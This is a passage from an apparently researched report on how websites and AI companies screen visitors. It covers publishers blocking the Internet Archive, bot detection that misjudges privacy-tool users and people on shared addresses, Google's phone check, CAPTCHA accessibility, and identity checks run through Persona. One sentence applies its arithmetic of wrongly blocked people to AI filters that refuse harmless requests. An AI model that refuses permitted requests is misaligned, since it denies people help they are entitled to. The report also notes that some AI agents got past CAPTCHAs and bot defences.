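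The figure of more than 340 local American outlets comes from the same reporters' count in May 2026. The number did not necessarily rise by 100 in four months, because the January count included national and foreign titles and the May count included only local ones. About 87 percent of the sites in the January count belonged to one company, USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett), so hundreds of editors did not each weigh the question.

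Publishers reason that blocking GPTBot gains them little if OpenAI can read the same article in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. *The Atlantic* blocks the Archive. Its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, called the Archive an amazing resource but worried that its contents would also reach "everybody who's building some kind of subsidiary AI".

The Internet Archive says on its help pages that these fears are unfounded. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, says the Archive built it for human readers, limits how fast anyone can take pages from it, and watches for new patterns of scraping. He describes the Wayback Machine as collateral damage in a conflict between AI companies and publishers. The help page relies on Deck for the word "unfounded", but Deck made a narrower point on the radio programme *Marketplace Tech*, saying that many publishers had acted out of fear and that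 none could point to a particular AI company or to direct evidence that anyone had taken their articles from the Archive.

There is some evidence that AI developers have used the Archive, though not for what publishers allege. In 2023 the *Washington Post* analysed C4, a dataset Google had filtered from a 2019 Common Crawl collection, and found the Wayback Machine among the 200 most heavily represented of about 15 million sites. Saved pages had therefore reached a training dataset, but through another nonprofit's crawler and several years before the current dispute. In May 2023 the Archive went offline for a time when machines rented from Amazon sent tens of thousands of requests a second for the text of out-of-copyright books. Graham told Nieman Lab that an AI company was responsible and later made a donation. The incident shows that an AI company was willing to take a great deal from the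 Archive at once, but it was taking old books rather than recent news.

Publishers reasonably see a risk here, especially as direct crawling becomes harder. Still, blocking the Archive closes only one route to their pages. Seiden's team found that chatbots often get recent pages through search engines, which nearly all of these publishers still allow.

The harm to the public is easier to show than the benefit to publishers. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 percent of web pages from 2013 were no longer available a decade later. Sawood Alam, a data scientist at the Archive, calculated that the Wayback Machine had saved about 15 percent of the vanished pages in Pew's sample. More than 100 news articles a month cite its copies or rely on them to check a claim. A researcher at the *New York Times* told Graham that the paper uses the Wayback Machine to find material missing from its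 own archives. If the Archive is not allowed to copy a page before it disappears, nobody can save it later, so the loss is permanent, unlike a lost visitor or a delayed page.

A compromise seems possible, because publishers worry about who can read the copies, not whether they exist. The Archive could save an article the day it appears but show it to the public only after some months, when it has lost most of its commercial value. Reporters checking a statement a politician deleted last week would have to wait or ask for access, but historians would lose nothing. Publishers would have to trust the Archive's security, and the Archive would have to hold back pages it has always shown.

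### Why libraries and museums resist login walls

A login wall would solve many of the problems that crawlers cause libraries and museums, and some already use one for the journals and databases they license for their members. They can do that because they know who their members are, but an online collection has no fixed membership. Someone might find a photograph of their grandmother's village through a search engine, look at it for a minute and never come back. That person is unlikely to create an account, and probably wouldn't find the photograph at all, because pages behind a login wall usually disappear from search results.

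Many of the works are also out of copyright, and institutions have spent years and public money making them free to use. New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art, for example, released about 375,000 images in 2017 for anyone to use without permission. An account requirement would put a new condition on using them.

Librarians also object that a login creates a record of what people search for. Their profession has long treated what people read as confidential, and 48 American states have laws that protect library records. A reader can search an open catalogue for bankruptcy, a disease or a banned political movement without leaving a name. If the catalogue required a login, the library would have to protect a list of such searches from thieves and sometimes hand it over to the police. It could delete the list every night, but many catalogues run on outside companies' software, and readers would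 have to trust those companies too.

Login walls can still be useful where the load is heaviest. The crawlers in Weinberg's survey tried to download every version of every image, so a museum could require an account only for bulk downloads of its largest files and leave its pages and ordinary images open. Casual visitors would keep their privacy, though a scholar who needed thousands of the largest files would give some up.

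## Who bot detection shuts out by mistake

A site that won't put up a login wall has to guess whether each incoming request is from a person or a program. The people it mistakes for programs tend to be those who hide from trackers, share an internet address with hundreds of strangers, own an unusual phone, or use a computer in a way the detector's makers did not expect.

### How a detector scores a visitor

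A detector usually starts with the network address. It can look up which network owns the address, roughly where it is, and whether it has sent abusive traffic before. An address in a data centre counts against a visitor, because most people connect from home, work or a phone network. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it also sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. The content and order of that list depend on the software, according to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, so a site can notice when a program that identifies itself as Chrome sends a list that doesn't match Chrome's.

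Once the page loads, a script can collect the visitor's browser fingerprint. Trackers use fingerprints to recognise visitors, but bot detectors mostly check whether the details in a fingerprint are consistent with each other. Castle, a company that sells bot detection, gives the example of a browser that identifies itself as Chrome 134 but lacks a graphics feature that Chrome 134 should have, which means that either something has altered the browser or it is not Chrome.

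Some detectors also record what a visitor does. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, tested how much this reveals by building a website where seven AI browsing agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum. Behaviour distinguished agents from people much better than browser details alone, which were a weak guide, especially where several agents ran the same browser. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, and some clicked a button without first moving the mouse to it. A program trained on such differences detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's detection caught one, so companies will probably add more behavioural tests to their detectors.

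Device attestation replaces much of this guesswork. A protected chip, or a protected part of the main processor, signs a description of the device and its software, and the owner can't edit the description. The site then only has to decide which devices and software to accept.

Every signal except attestation indicates only how likely it is that a visitor is a bot, and the detector combines these signals into a score. Cloudflare's models, for example, give each request a bot score, and the site's owner writes rules for handling it, according to Giotsas and Fayed's *One IP address, many users*, an October 2025 post on the company's blog. A person can therefore lose access because the score was wrong or because the owner's rule was too strict.

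### Why privacy tools raise suspicion

Trackers recognise people by their differences, so privacy tools try to make users look alike. A tool may report the same time zone for all its users, withhold details of their graphics hardware, or send their traffic through a few shared addresses. This works against trackers because it makes users hard to tell apart. But identical visitors also look like many copies of one program, and the standardised details often contradict other information available to the site.

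Castle compared LibreWolf, a version of Firefox that protects privacy by default, with ordinary Firefox on the same computer. LibreWolf reported a different screen resolution and number of processor cores, and it withheld the graphics details. It also reported Iceland's time zone, although the tester was in France. Iceland uses universal time all year, so its time zone is a convenient one for all users to share. But detectors look for contradictions such as a time zone that doesn't match the location of the IP address. No single oddity would be enough to identify a visitor as a bot, but several together may lead to a puzzle or a block.

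An ad blocker may stop the detection script from running, which makes the visitor look like the most basic crawlers, since they don't run scripts either. A VPN, which routes a person's traffic through a company's servers, gives them an address that bots may also have used. Site owners also make mistakes in their own rules. Castle often sees rules that block any session using more than two addresses in five minutes, which can block someone using a phone on a mobile network.

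The errors can also reinforce themselves. If a detector wrongly marks LibreWolf users as bots and its maker trains the next version on those records, that version learns to treat LibreWolf as a sign of a bot. Castle has an interest in presenting itself as the careful exception, and it gives no error rates. Still, a company that sells detection gains little by admitting that the whole industry makes these mistakes.

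A privacy-minded visitor could avoid some of this by letting sites take an accurate fingerprint, but would lose the privacy the tool was meant to protect. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, the techniques that expose bots can also identify an anonymous visitor as a known user, even one who has deleted their cookies or opened a private window. The visitor has no practical way to check whether a site is using these techniques to detect bots or to recognize returning users.

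### How an average hides the burden

Even a low error rate can affect some people much more than others. Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 visits in a month, each from a different visitor, and half the visitors are people. An even split is realistic, since Search Engine Journal reported that Cloudflare's figures for early June 2026 showed bots overtaking people in requests for web pages. If the site wrongly blocks 1 percent of the people, it shuts out 5,000, which its owner might find acceptable.

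Now suppose that 10,000 of the 500,000 people use privacy tools, and the site blocks 20 percent of them, or 2,000. The other 490,000 people receive the remaining 3,000 blocks, a rate of about 0.6 percent. People with privacy tools make up 2 percent of the human visitors but receive 40 percent of the mistaken blocks, and they are about 33 times as likely as other people to be blocked.

The owner would have trouble seeing this. If the detector also stops 450,000 of the 500,000 bots, people make up only 1.1 percent of everything it blocks, and the owner could truthfully report that about 99 percent of blocks were correct. An owner who wanted to reduce the mistakes would get more from working on ordinary browsers, because halving the error rate for those would spare 1,500 people, while halving it for privacy tools would spare 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to filters that refuse harmless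 requests to AI models.

A simple detector could reach that 20 percent as follows. Suppose 100,000 of the bots also hide their browser details. Bots then outnumber people ten to one among visitors who hide them, so such a visitor has about a 91 percent chance of being a bot. The site blocks only above 95 percent, so hiding details alone does not get a visitor blocked. Suppose also that 30 percent of bots and 5 percent of people use VPNs, a ratio of six to one. A detector that treats the two traits as unrelated multiplies ten by six to get odds of 60 to 1, a 98 percent chance that the visitor is a bot, and so blocks everyone who has both.

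But the traits are related, because people who install a privacy browser are more likely to use a VPN. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 people do, along with 30,000 of the 100,000 bots. The true odds that a visitor with both traits is a bot are then 15 to 1, or about 94 percent, which is below the site's limit. The detector blocked those 2,000 people because it treated the two traits as independent evidence.

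A better calculation would let them in, but it would also let in the 30,000 bots that look the same. A library catalogue might cope with that, but a shop that keeps receiving stolen card numbers might not. Moving the limit only changes which mistake the site makes. An extra check works better because it gives the 2,000 people a way to show they aren't bots, and an anonymous token would let them do so without giving up their privacy.

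Real error rates are hard to find, because the people a site blocks are missing from its figures, as Chua and colleagues warned. Even the seller may not know how often the detector is wrong.

### What 10,000 websites did to automated browsers

Researchers can measure how sites treat visitors they know to be programs. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) sent automated browsers to the homepages of the 10,000 most popular websites between late February and early March 2026. They visited each site four times, using Firefox and Chromium (the open-source browser on which Chrome is built), each with an ordinary window and in "headless" mode, which shows no window and is common in research. All the visits came from one data centre in Nuremberg, and the four visits to each site used the same IP address.

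Headless Chromium was refused by 15.2 percent of sites, compared with 6.8 to 7.2 percent for the other three set-ups. Of the 6,936 sites that responded to both versions of Chromium, 772 refused only the headless one and 14 refused only the one with a window. Headless Chromium identifies itself in each request, and a follow-up test found that this alone explained about three-quarters of the refusals that only the headless version received.

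The company that served the site mattered far more than the site's popularity:

| Company serving the site | Share of its sites that refused at least one set-up |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 37.0% |
| Akamai | 26.4% |
| Amazon | 16.3% |
| Fastly | 15.6% |
| Microsoft | 14.8% |
| Google | 5.1% |

Cloudflare turns on bot detection by default for its free customers, so some site owners may never have decided to block anyone. Visitors can't always tell what blocked them. Akamai mostly returned generic error pages, which a researcher could easily mistake for a broken site. Gundelach and colleagues attribute 82 percent of the refusals to bot detection and the rest to other causes, such as regional blocks or faulty servers.

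Gundelach's team also read 81 papers that used automated browsers to study websites, all from leading security, privacy and web research conferences. Eighty-three percent did not mention blocking, and only 5 percent gave a blocking rate. This matters to the public because much of what people know about online tracking comes from such studies. Annamalai and colleagues, whose 2025 work the team cites, found that automated visits missed up to 45 percent of the fingerprinting sites that real users encountered, and that blocking was one of the main causes. Bot detection can therefore hide from researchers some of the tracking that leads people to use privacy tools.

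The study's 7 percent figure is not an estimate of how often people get blocked. Every visitor was a program, so none of the refusals was a false positive like the one in the invented example. The visits came from a data centre, which would have raised suspicion before any browser did anything, and nobody browsed the same sites by hand for comparison. Someone browsing from home would presumably be refused less often, though someone whose VPN uses data centre addresses might not be. The study also covered only homepages and counted only explicit refusals, so it would have missed a site that loaded normally but showed the browser something different.

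The differences between companies probably carry over to people. More than a fifth of the 10,000 sites used Cloudflare, and a browser that gets a bad score from Cloudflare on one of them is likely to get one on many others. A person with an unusual browser may therefore be refused across the web, and switching sites won't help much.

### Hundreds of people at one address

Some people look suspicious because of decisions their internet provider made. The older system of internet addresses, IPv4, has room for only about 4.3 billion, and the largest blocks went to organisations in North America and Europe decades ago. Providers that arrived later often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address, usually without the customers knowing. This practice is called carrier-grade network address translation. If one customer attacks a site and the site blocks the address, all of them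 lose access.

Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, measured how common such addresses are using the request logs of a large content delivery network, which serves web pages from many locations. They could not see who was behind an address, so they inferred sharing from its traffic. One household's requests are erratic, but those of many households together rise and fall in a smooth daily curve. The researchers looked for such curves over three weekdays in July 2025 and found addresses with at least 50 to 100 subscribers each. These made up 1.6 percent of active IPv4 addresses but sent 41.1 percent of the requests.

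The share of traffic that came from shared internet addresses was 29 percent in Europe, 32 percent in North America, and more than half in Africa and Asia. It reached 83 percent in Nigeria, 92 percent in Ethiopia and 97 percent in Somalia. In Nigeria, nearly all of the traffic from shared addresses came over mobile networks. The newer address system, IPv6, has more than enough addresses for everyone, but in Africa less than a fifth of the traffic from shared addresses came from customers who had IPv6.

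Sharing an address harms people only when a site acts on it, and Giotsas and Fayed have the best evidence that sites do. The fault lay more in the sites' rules than in the bot scores. Cloudflare's software labeled 4.8 percent of requests from the typical shared address as bots, compared with 4.7 percent from the typical unshared one. On average, shared addresses had a lower share of bot requests, 7 percent compared with 13.1 percent. Yet Cloudflare's customers limited the request rate of shared addresses three times as often as unshared ones.

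Rate limits probably shut people out by mistake because a limit designed for one household can apply to a whole neighbourhood that shares an address. If a site allows 100 requests a minute from each address, 500 people who share one and each open a page a minute will exceed the limit. Digital rights campaigners recommend rate limits as one of the gentler defences, and they are gentle for most readers in rich countries, but in Lagos they may block legitimate readers.

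These figures come from Cloudflare's study of its own product, which found the software fair and customers' rules at fault. They also count addresses, and an address with hundreds of users is more likely to have a real abuser among them, so some of the limits were probably a response to real abuse. Neither study measured how many people in Nigeria or Somalia failed to open a page. But the remedy is fairly easy, because a site that knows an address is shared can set a higher limit for it. Cloudflare says it is using its findings to improve its products. Hsu's team notes that a technical document published in May 2026 proposes a way for network operators to report which of their addresses are shared, though it isn't clear how many will.

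### Google's phone check

Google's check, announced on 22 April 2026, asks a suspicious visitor to scan a QR code with a phone. It approves the device rather than guessing about the person. Zhen describes its purpose as making automated fraud too expensive, since a bot would need a person with a phone. Existing reCAPTCHA customers joined the new platform automatically, and Google says the platform's fraud data already protects more than 14 million web domains.

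According to Google's help page, an Android phone needs Google Play Services version 25.41.30 or later. An iPhone or iPad needs iOS or iPadOS 15 or later, and on some older versions the owner must install an app. The requirement existed before the announcement. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, found an Internet Archive copy of the page from October 2025 that listed a slightly earlier version of Play Services.

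Phones without Google's software fail the check because it relies on Play Services to verify the phone. People who install GrapheneOS, CalyxOS or similar systems often do so to avoid that software, which sends data to Google. They can pass by installing it or borrowing a compatible phone. Desktop users face the same requirement because they need a compatible phone to scan the QR code.

In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, Doctorow (2026) compares the check with Web Environment Integrity, a 2023 Google proposal that would have let websites demand attestation before showing a page. Google abandoned it after public protests. Doctorow, writing for EFF, fears that sites with this power would turn away people who block ads, or who use add-ons to reformat pages because they have photosensitive epilepsy or trouble with low contrast. The phone check doesn't go that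 far now, since Google's requirements concern the phone's software and don't mention ad blockers or add-ons. Doctorow's worry is about what sites could ask for once visitors are used to attestation.

Google calls the phone check "an experimental challenge type in Preview" and offers picture and sound tests to anyone who can't complete it. Android Authority reported in May that a suspicious visitor would get the QR code instead of the old image puzzles, but a GrapheneOS owner can still get in by passing a picture or sound test. However, Google introduced the phone check because software had become good at the older tests, so it has the same reason to drop them that sites would have once most visitors held credentials.

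Google is also testing a check that uses a webcam to record a visitor's hand making a gesture, such as a wave, and extracts the positions of points on the hand (McNeal, 2026, *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA*). Picture and sound tests are again the alternative. InfoQ's *Google Introduces Cloud Fraud Defense as Successor to reCAPTCHA* (2026) reports that, under a change Google announced earlier that year, a site that installs reCAPTCHA becomes the data controller, the party responsible for deciding how its visitors' data is used. A hobbyist who runs a discussion forum may not realise this.

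### Disabled visitors and their agents

Each kind of test excludes somebody. Blind people can't solve a picture puzzle, deaf people can't use the sound version, and some people can't hold up a hand and wave. In the winter of 2023–24, the accessibility organisation WebAIM surveyed more than 1,500 users of screen readers, which are programs that read a page aloud or send it to a braille display. They rated CAPTCHAs the most troublesome thing on the web. *Broken Access* (2026), a study of how people log in with screen readers, cites a smaller survey of 20 users who also complained about badly designed CAPTCHAs.

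hCaptcha, a rival of reCAPTCHA, acknowledges that not everyone can solve a visual test and offers a text version, but blind visitors get it only on sites that enable it. Silktide, which sells accessibility software, reports that audio versions are often broken, missing or almost as hard as the pictures, and that time limits prevent people with cognitive disabilities from passing. Silktide benefits from describing the web as inaccessible and gives no figures, but its account fits what screen reader users have told researchers for years.

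Software can now pass many of the tests. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* describes sites set up with a range of defences, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's tools, and some of the AI agents tested got through all of them. A picture puzzle can therefore admit a bot and refuse a blind person. Silent background checks help by removing the puzzle, but those that rely on behaviour risk shutting out other disabled people. Someone who dictates text may fill in a form without pressing a key, and someone who uses only a keyboard never moves the mouse towards a button. Wang and colleagues found much the same habits in AI agents. Their human comparison group was 56 undergraduates, so the study can't show how often a behavioural detector would mistake a disabled person for a program.

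AI agents are also becoming assistive tools. Newsworthy, an Australian news site, describes how an agent that works through the parts of a page, much as a screen reader does, could help disabled people use badly built websites. A person who can't operate a date picker, for example, could ask an agent to book an appointment. Wang and colleagues designed their detector to recognise agents regardless of intent, so that each site can set its own policy. If a clinic's site uses such a detector to block all agents, it will turn away patients who rely on them even when the detector works correctly, and a more accurate detector would block these patients more reliably.

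The clinic's site could make an exception for disabled people's agents, but it would have to identify them. A signature can show which company runs an agent but not why its user needs it. Asking users to declare a disability would make them disclose medical information to get access that others already have. It would be simpler to judge an agent by what it does, since one that books a single appointment puts no more load on the site than the patient would.

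## What happens to identity data after it is collected

An identity check collects a name, a face and a date of birth, which somebody then has to store or delete. A bot detector can turn people away without learning their names. If it wrongly blocks someone, the site can change its rule and let them in, but nobody can take back a passport photo after a thief has copied it.

### From document to decision

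Companies usually hire a specialist to run these checks, and Anthropic and OpenAI both use a company called Persona. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, lists the game platform Roblox and the scooter company Lime among its other customers. A check with a document and a selfie typically works like this:

1. The user photographs a government document. Software reads the name, date of birth and document number, and looks for signs of forgery.
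2. The user takes a live selfie, and the software tries to tell a real face from a photograph or screen in front of the camera.
3. The software converts the face on the document and the face in the selfie into templates, which are lists of numbers that describe a face, and measures how far apart the two lists are.
4. The company may also compare the user's details with lists of people it must not serve, such as government sanctions lists.
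5. The vendor reports the result and keeps the images for a period that its customer chooses.
6. If the check fails, the user can usually retry or appeal, and an appeal may put the images in front of a member of staff.

Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the comparison. Suppose the document photo gives (3, 7, 2) and the selfie gives (4, 6, 2). The differences are 1, 1 and 0, so the distance is √(1² + 1² + 0²), or about 1.4. A stranger's face might give (8, 1, 5), which is about 8.4 from the document photo. With a limit of 3, the software accepts the owner and rejects the stranger. With a limit of 1, it would also reject the owner, whose selfie might differ from the document photo because the photo is nine years old.

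An identity check uses a face template to compare one face with one document. Anyone who keeps the template could also search for that face among millions of others, so some privacy laws treat face templates more strictly than ordinary photographs. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes Anthropic's privacy policy, which lists these templates among the data the company may collect.

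### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic began limited identity checks in April 2026. A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July covers them for consumer accounts but not for business ones, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026). Users may have to verify their identity when they try to use "certain capabilities", during what Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* calls routine platform integrity checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. Anthropic has not said what share of users will be checked, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. Anthropic also doesn't list the capabilities, so users can't know in advance what might prompt a request for their passport.

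OpenAI runs two kinds of check. One verifies developers and businesses so they can use certain models and features, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. The other checks age. ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use it. If it wrongly moves an adult to the teen version, they can then prove their age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

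| | Anthropic's identity check | OpenAI's identity check | OpenAI's age check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user shows | Physical ID, possibly a selfie | Physical ID, possibly a selfie | Selfie, ID or both, depending on the country |
| Who holds the images | Persona | Persona | Persona |
| When the images go | Not stated | Not stated on the help page; within a year, according to Persona | Within 7 days |

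In Italy, OpenAI deactivated the accounts of users who missed a deadline for proving their age. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, they can recover their accounts through Stripe, a payments company. Adults who also want to leave the teen version must then verify their age with Persona, so two outside companies check the same person.

For their identity checks, Anthropic and OpenAI accept only physical documents and refuse digital ones, including mobile driving licences. Neither company's help page gives a reason. A screenshot is easy to fake, but a licence with a cryptographic signature is harder to forge than a photo of a plastic card. Some digital licences can also reveal only a single fact, like the credentials described earlier, whereas a photo of the card shows everything printed on it. OpenAI's age check lets users cover their ID numbers before they upload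 the picture, but its identity check requires an uncropped and unaltered image.

Anthropic promises not to train models on verification data or share it for marketing. It says the images stay with Persona and that its own staff look at records there only when necessary, for example to review an appeal. As data controller, Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the data, but its help page doesn't give a retention period. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* reports that the privacy policy doesn't give one either.

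### The Discord breach

The best-known theft of identity documents from such checks happened at Discord, a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users. Discord collected the documents to check ages, not to prevent misuse of AI, but storing them carries much the same risk for either purpose.

On 3 October 2025 Discord announced that an intruder had accessed its customer support data, including a "small number" of ID images. Six days later it put the number of users whose ID images were exposed at about 70,000 and named 5CA, a customer support contractor, as the source of the breach. The intruder wanted a ransom. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the data may also have included names, email and IP addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and conversations with support staff.

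SecurityWeek's *Customer Service Firm 5CA Denies Responsibility for Discord Data Breach* reports that the attackers claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of photos showing more than 2.1 million IDs. That is about 0.7 megabytes each, a plausible size for a photo, but both numbers come from people who were demanding money. Discord, which counted 70,000 affected users, also had reason to prefer a low number. Several photos per person can't explain the difference, since 2.1 million images from 70,000 users would be 30 each. TechRadar's *Discord reveals more on data breach* reports that the attackers also claimed to have records on 5.5 million users, which Discord disputed.

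The companies also disagreed about who was responsible. 5CA said that none of its systems were involved, that it had never handled government IDs for Discord, and that "human error" may have caused the incident. Zendesk, whose support software the attackers reportedly accessed, said nobody had broken into its systems. Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked* reports that the attackers said they had used a support agent's login for 58 hours. If that is true, most of the denials could be accurate, because someone with a working password doesn't need to break in. But 5CA's statement that it never handled the IDs contradicts Discord's account.

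The stolen IDs came from appeals against automated age checks. An automated check can delete a document as soon as it has read the date of birth, but an appeal needs a human reviewer, so the document has to be kept until the reviewer sees it. EFF (2026) explains that Discord had routed these uploads through its general ticketing system. Support software keeps old messages for the next agent to read and lets many agents open them, which is sensible for billing complaints but dangerous when the messages contain passports.

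Appeals also collect documents from people the software misjudges. EFF says that facial age estimation is notoriously unreliable for people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and disabled people. If so, people in those groups probably had to send Discord more documents than other users to appeal wrong estimates, and more of them may have had documents stolen.

Discord has since moved ID checks to dedicated vendors, and EFF accepts that this is an improvement. Anthropic's arrangement avoids Discord's earlier mistake, because its staff review appeals inside Persona's platform and don't copy the images into Anthropic's own systems.

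Users who fail an identity check may send their documents by email instead. OpenAI warns on its organization page that results "cannot be manually overridden" and that it will not give details of a decision, though a user who fails keeps their existing access. In *“Organization could not be verified”*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer said they had emailed a picture of their passport to OpenAI support after their passport, driving licence and national ID all failed. A warning in the same thread asked people not to do this. Another developer wrote in *Requesting Staff Assistance* that their Taiwanese ID, in Chinese, had not matched their account, in English, and that the system then locked before they could try a passport. Two complaints can't show how common such failures are, but a company that gives rejected users no clear way to reach a reviewer should expect some of them to email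 their documents.

### Persona's exposed code

On 16 February 2026, three security researchers published code they had found at a Persona web address meant for government work. Persona had left source maps there, which are files that turn a web page's compressed code back into readable form. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) reports 2,456 accessible files. The files described 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with those of politicians and people on watchlists, and searching for bad publicity in 14 categories such as terrorism and espionage. Many people feared that Persona ran all these checks on anyone who verified a ChatGPT account.

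In *Post-incident review*, Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), explained that an engineer had created the test system on 4 February and allowed source maps to make debugging easier. Persona took it down 24 minutes after its security team heard about the post. Harris wrote that the system held no customer data and that no federal agency had ever used that domain. Every visitor's browser downloads the same code in compressed form anyway. Harris admitted that Persona's policy on source maps was unclear and that naming the test system "onyx" was a mistake. The name came from a Pokémon character, but US immigration authorities had used an unrelated surveillance product called Fivecast ONYX.

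On this account, the incident revealed what Persona's software can do, but nobody's documents leaked. Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, said that each customer chooses which checks to use and that none uses all 269. He also said that Persona worked with no federal agency, though it was seeking contracts to verify government employees.

*The watchers, pt. 2* (Celeste, 2026), by one of the researchers, reproduces ten emails exchanged with Song and separates what outsiders could check from what rested on Persona's word. Public certificate records show that Persona had run a server with "openai-watchlistdb" in its name since November 2023, which by Celeste's count was about 18 months before OpenAI told users about any identity check. Song replied that the server compared names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions lists, stored nothing and contained no code for analysing faces.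 Celeste had no way to test those statements. Nine of the researchers' 18 questions went unanswered, including what makes a selfie count as a "suspicious entity" and how often the software mistakes a live person for a fake.

Exposing the protective measure also hurt people who had not made the decisions. The first post identified engineers whose names appeared in code comments. Song said that some were interns or recent graduates and were receiving violent threats. Celeste removed the names.

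Better evidence for Persona's statements came in June. Song (2026) reports in *An independent code review of Persona's data practices* that the security firm Trail of Bits spent three engineering weeks reviewing the company's source code and its full history. The reviewers found no evidence against Persona's claims. They confirmed that the code limits storage to three years, and they found no backdoor for the police and no face analysis in the service that screens names.

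Song acknowledges that the review has limits. A company determined to hide something could keep it out of the code, and Trail of Bits saw no customer data. Persona commissioned the work, and the reviewers tested claims that Song had already made. The finding that Persona retains no biometric data "as defined by GDPR" may also reassure people more than it should. Under that law, a photograph of a face counts as biometric data only if someone processes it with special techniques to identify the person, so the same finding could be true of a vendor that keeps passport photos and selfies.

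How long Persona keeps documents has been unclear elsewhere too. Discord told users that facial scans never left their devices, but an archived page said British users in a trial with Persona might have their information stored for up to seven days. Song told Gioino that Persona deleted the information immediately. Discord and Persona both said the trial lasted less than a month and ended before anyone found the code. A week after the researchers' post, Discord announced that facial age estimation would have to run entirely on the user's device and that Persona "did not meet that bar".

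### New uses for stored identities

Better security would help against thieves and careless engineers, but it would not prevent function creep, which can happen even when a company protects its data perfectly, obeys the law and acts in good faith. Reusing a verified identity costs much less than collecting one, so anyone who later finds a use for it has good reason to take the existing record instead of asking the person again. The person, who agreed only to the original use, may never hear about the new one.

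An earlier version of Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* promised that verification data would stay between "you, Persona, and Anthropic". The newer version replaces Persona with "our fraud prevention partners" and lets them use the data for verification and fraud prevention. The change may only make room for a second vendor, and preventing fraud is close to the original purpose. But the page no longer names the companies that might hold users' data.

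Courts and police are a more obvious source of new uses. Anthropic's promise not to share identity data has an exception for valid legal demands, as it must. Trail of Bits found no backdoor, which is reassuring about secret access, but a court can order disclosure without one. Celeste asked Song what legal process would let the police see records of people whom screening had rejected, and got no answer.

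An identity check makes less difference for customers who pay by card, because the card already links their name to the account. For someone with a free account and a pseudonymous email address, the check can connect a legal name to everything they have asked. EFF argues that people speak differently, or stop speaking, when they fear somebody could trace their words to a government ID. It made that argument about Discord, but people also ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes they would not discuss in a chat room.

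Comparing names with sanctions lists mostly harms people who are not on them. According to Song, more than 99 percent of the matches that Persona's screening produces are false. The share of all screened people who are wrongly matched can be much smaller. If a service screened a million people and got 500 matches, more than 495 people, or about one in 2,000, would come under suspicion by mistake. Song also says that 20 entries on the lists cause more than 40 percent of false matches, so a few people whose details resemble those entries get stopped repeatedly at different services.

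Persona's remedy for false matches is to collect more data. If a customer turns the feature on and the person consents, the software compares their face with public pictures of the listed person and dismisses the match if the faces differ. Song says this "can never hurt", and it probably spares many people a long delay. But people whose names match a listed person's are asked for a face scan that other users don't have to give, and their consent means little if refusing leaves them locked out. Song says OpenAI doesn't use the feature.

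Data can also pass to a new owner when a company fails. The DNA-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. That June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop it from selling customers' genetic data without their consent. A judge approved the sale later that month, and a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the business for $305 million. Customers could still delete their data, but the data of those who didn't went to the nonprofit. A buyer could acquire a database of passports in the same way.

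American bankruptcy law gives some protection when a company's privacy policy forbids the transfer of personal data. The company can't sell the data in breach of that policy unless a privacy ombudsman has reviewed the sale and a judge has approved it. The law helps little when the policy permits transfers. Under an older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, personal data would be transferred in a merger or bankruptcy, and such clauses are common. Song's statement that Persona will never sell user data does not settle what would happen to that data if someone bought Persona.

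### Why a vendor may still be safer

Alajaji and Jue (2026) argue in *Age Verification is a Privacy Nightmare* that every online age check forces people to reveal sensitive information to third parties. This is an overstatement, because age estimation that actually runs on the user's own phone doesn't send an image of their face to anyone. Document checks do usually involve a third party, but a specialist may protect the documents better than the company requesting the check.

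One advantage of using an outside company for verification is that identity documents and conversations are stored separately. OpenAI receives only a birth date or an age prediction from its age check, so a thief would have to break into both OpenAI and Persona to get a user's conversations and passport. The separation is weaker if one employee can see both. Anthropic's staff can open verification records through Persona's platform, so a thief might need only a stolen staff login, as may have been the case at Discord.

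Specialist vendors also have strong reasons to be careful. Song wrote that Persona had no interest in people's data because "the liability is too great and the fines are too high". A company whose whole business is identity would suffer more from a leak than a chat platform that also stored passports. But a vendor that serves OpenAI, Anthropic, Roblox and LinkedIn is a more attractive target for attackers than any one of them.

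Deleting identity data limits how much a thief can steal. If 1,000 people verify every day, a vendor that deletes documents after seven days holds about 7,000 people's documents at any moment. A vendor that keeps them for a year holds 365,000 people's, and one that keeps them for three years holds nearly 1.1 million. An age check can delete data quickly because it needs to confirm one fact once. An identity check meant to keep banned users out needs a lasting record, as a credential issuer does. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so OpenAI or Persona must keep enough data to detect a second attempt.

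The developer's best reason for an identity check therefore conflicts with the vendor's best privacy promise. The checks probably make it harder for banned users to return, but Anthropic and OpenAI give no figures in their help pages for how many come back or how many the checks stop. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether storing identity data for a year prevents much more abuse than storing it for a month.

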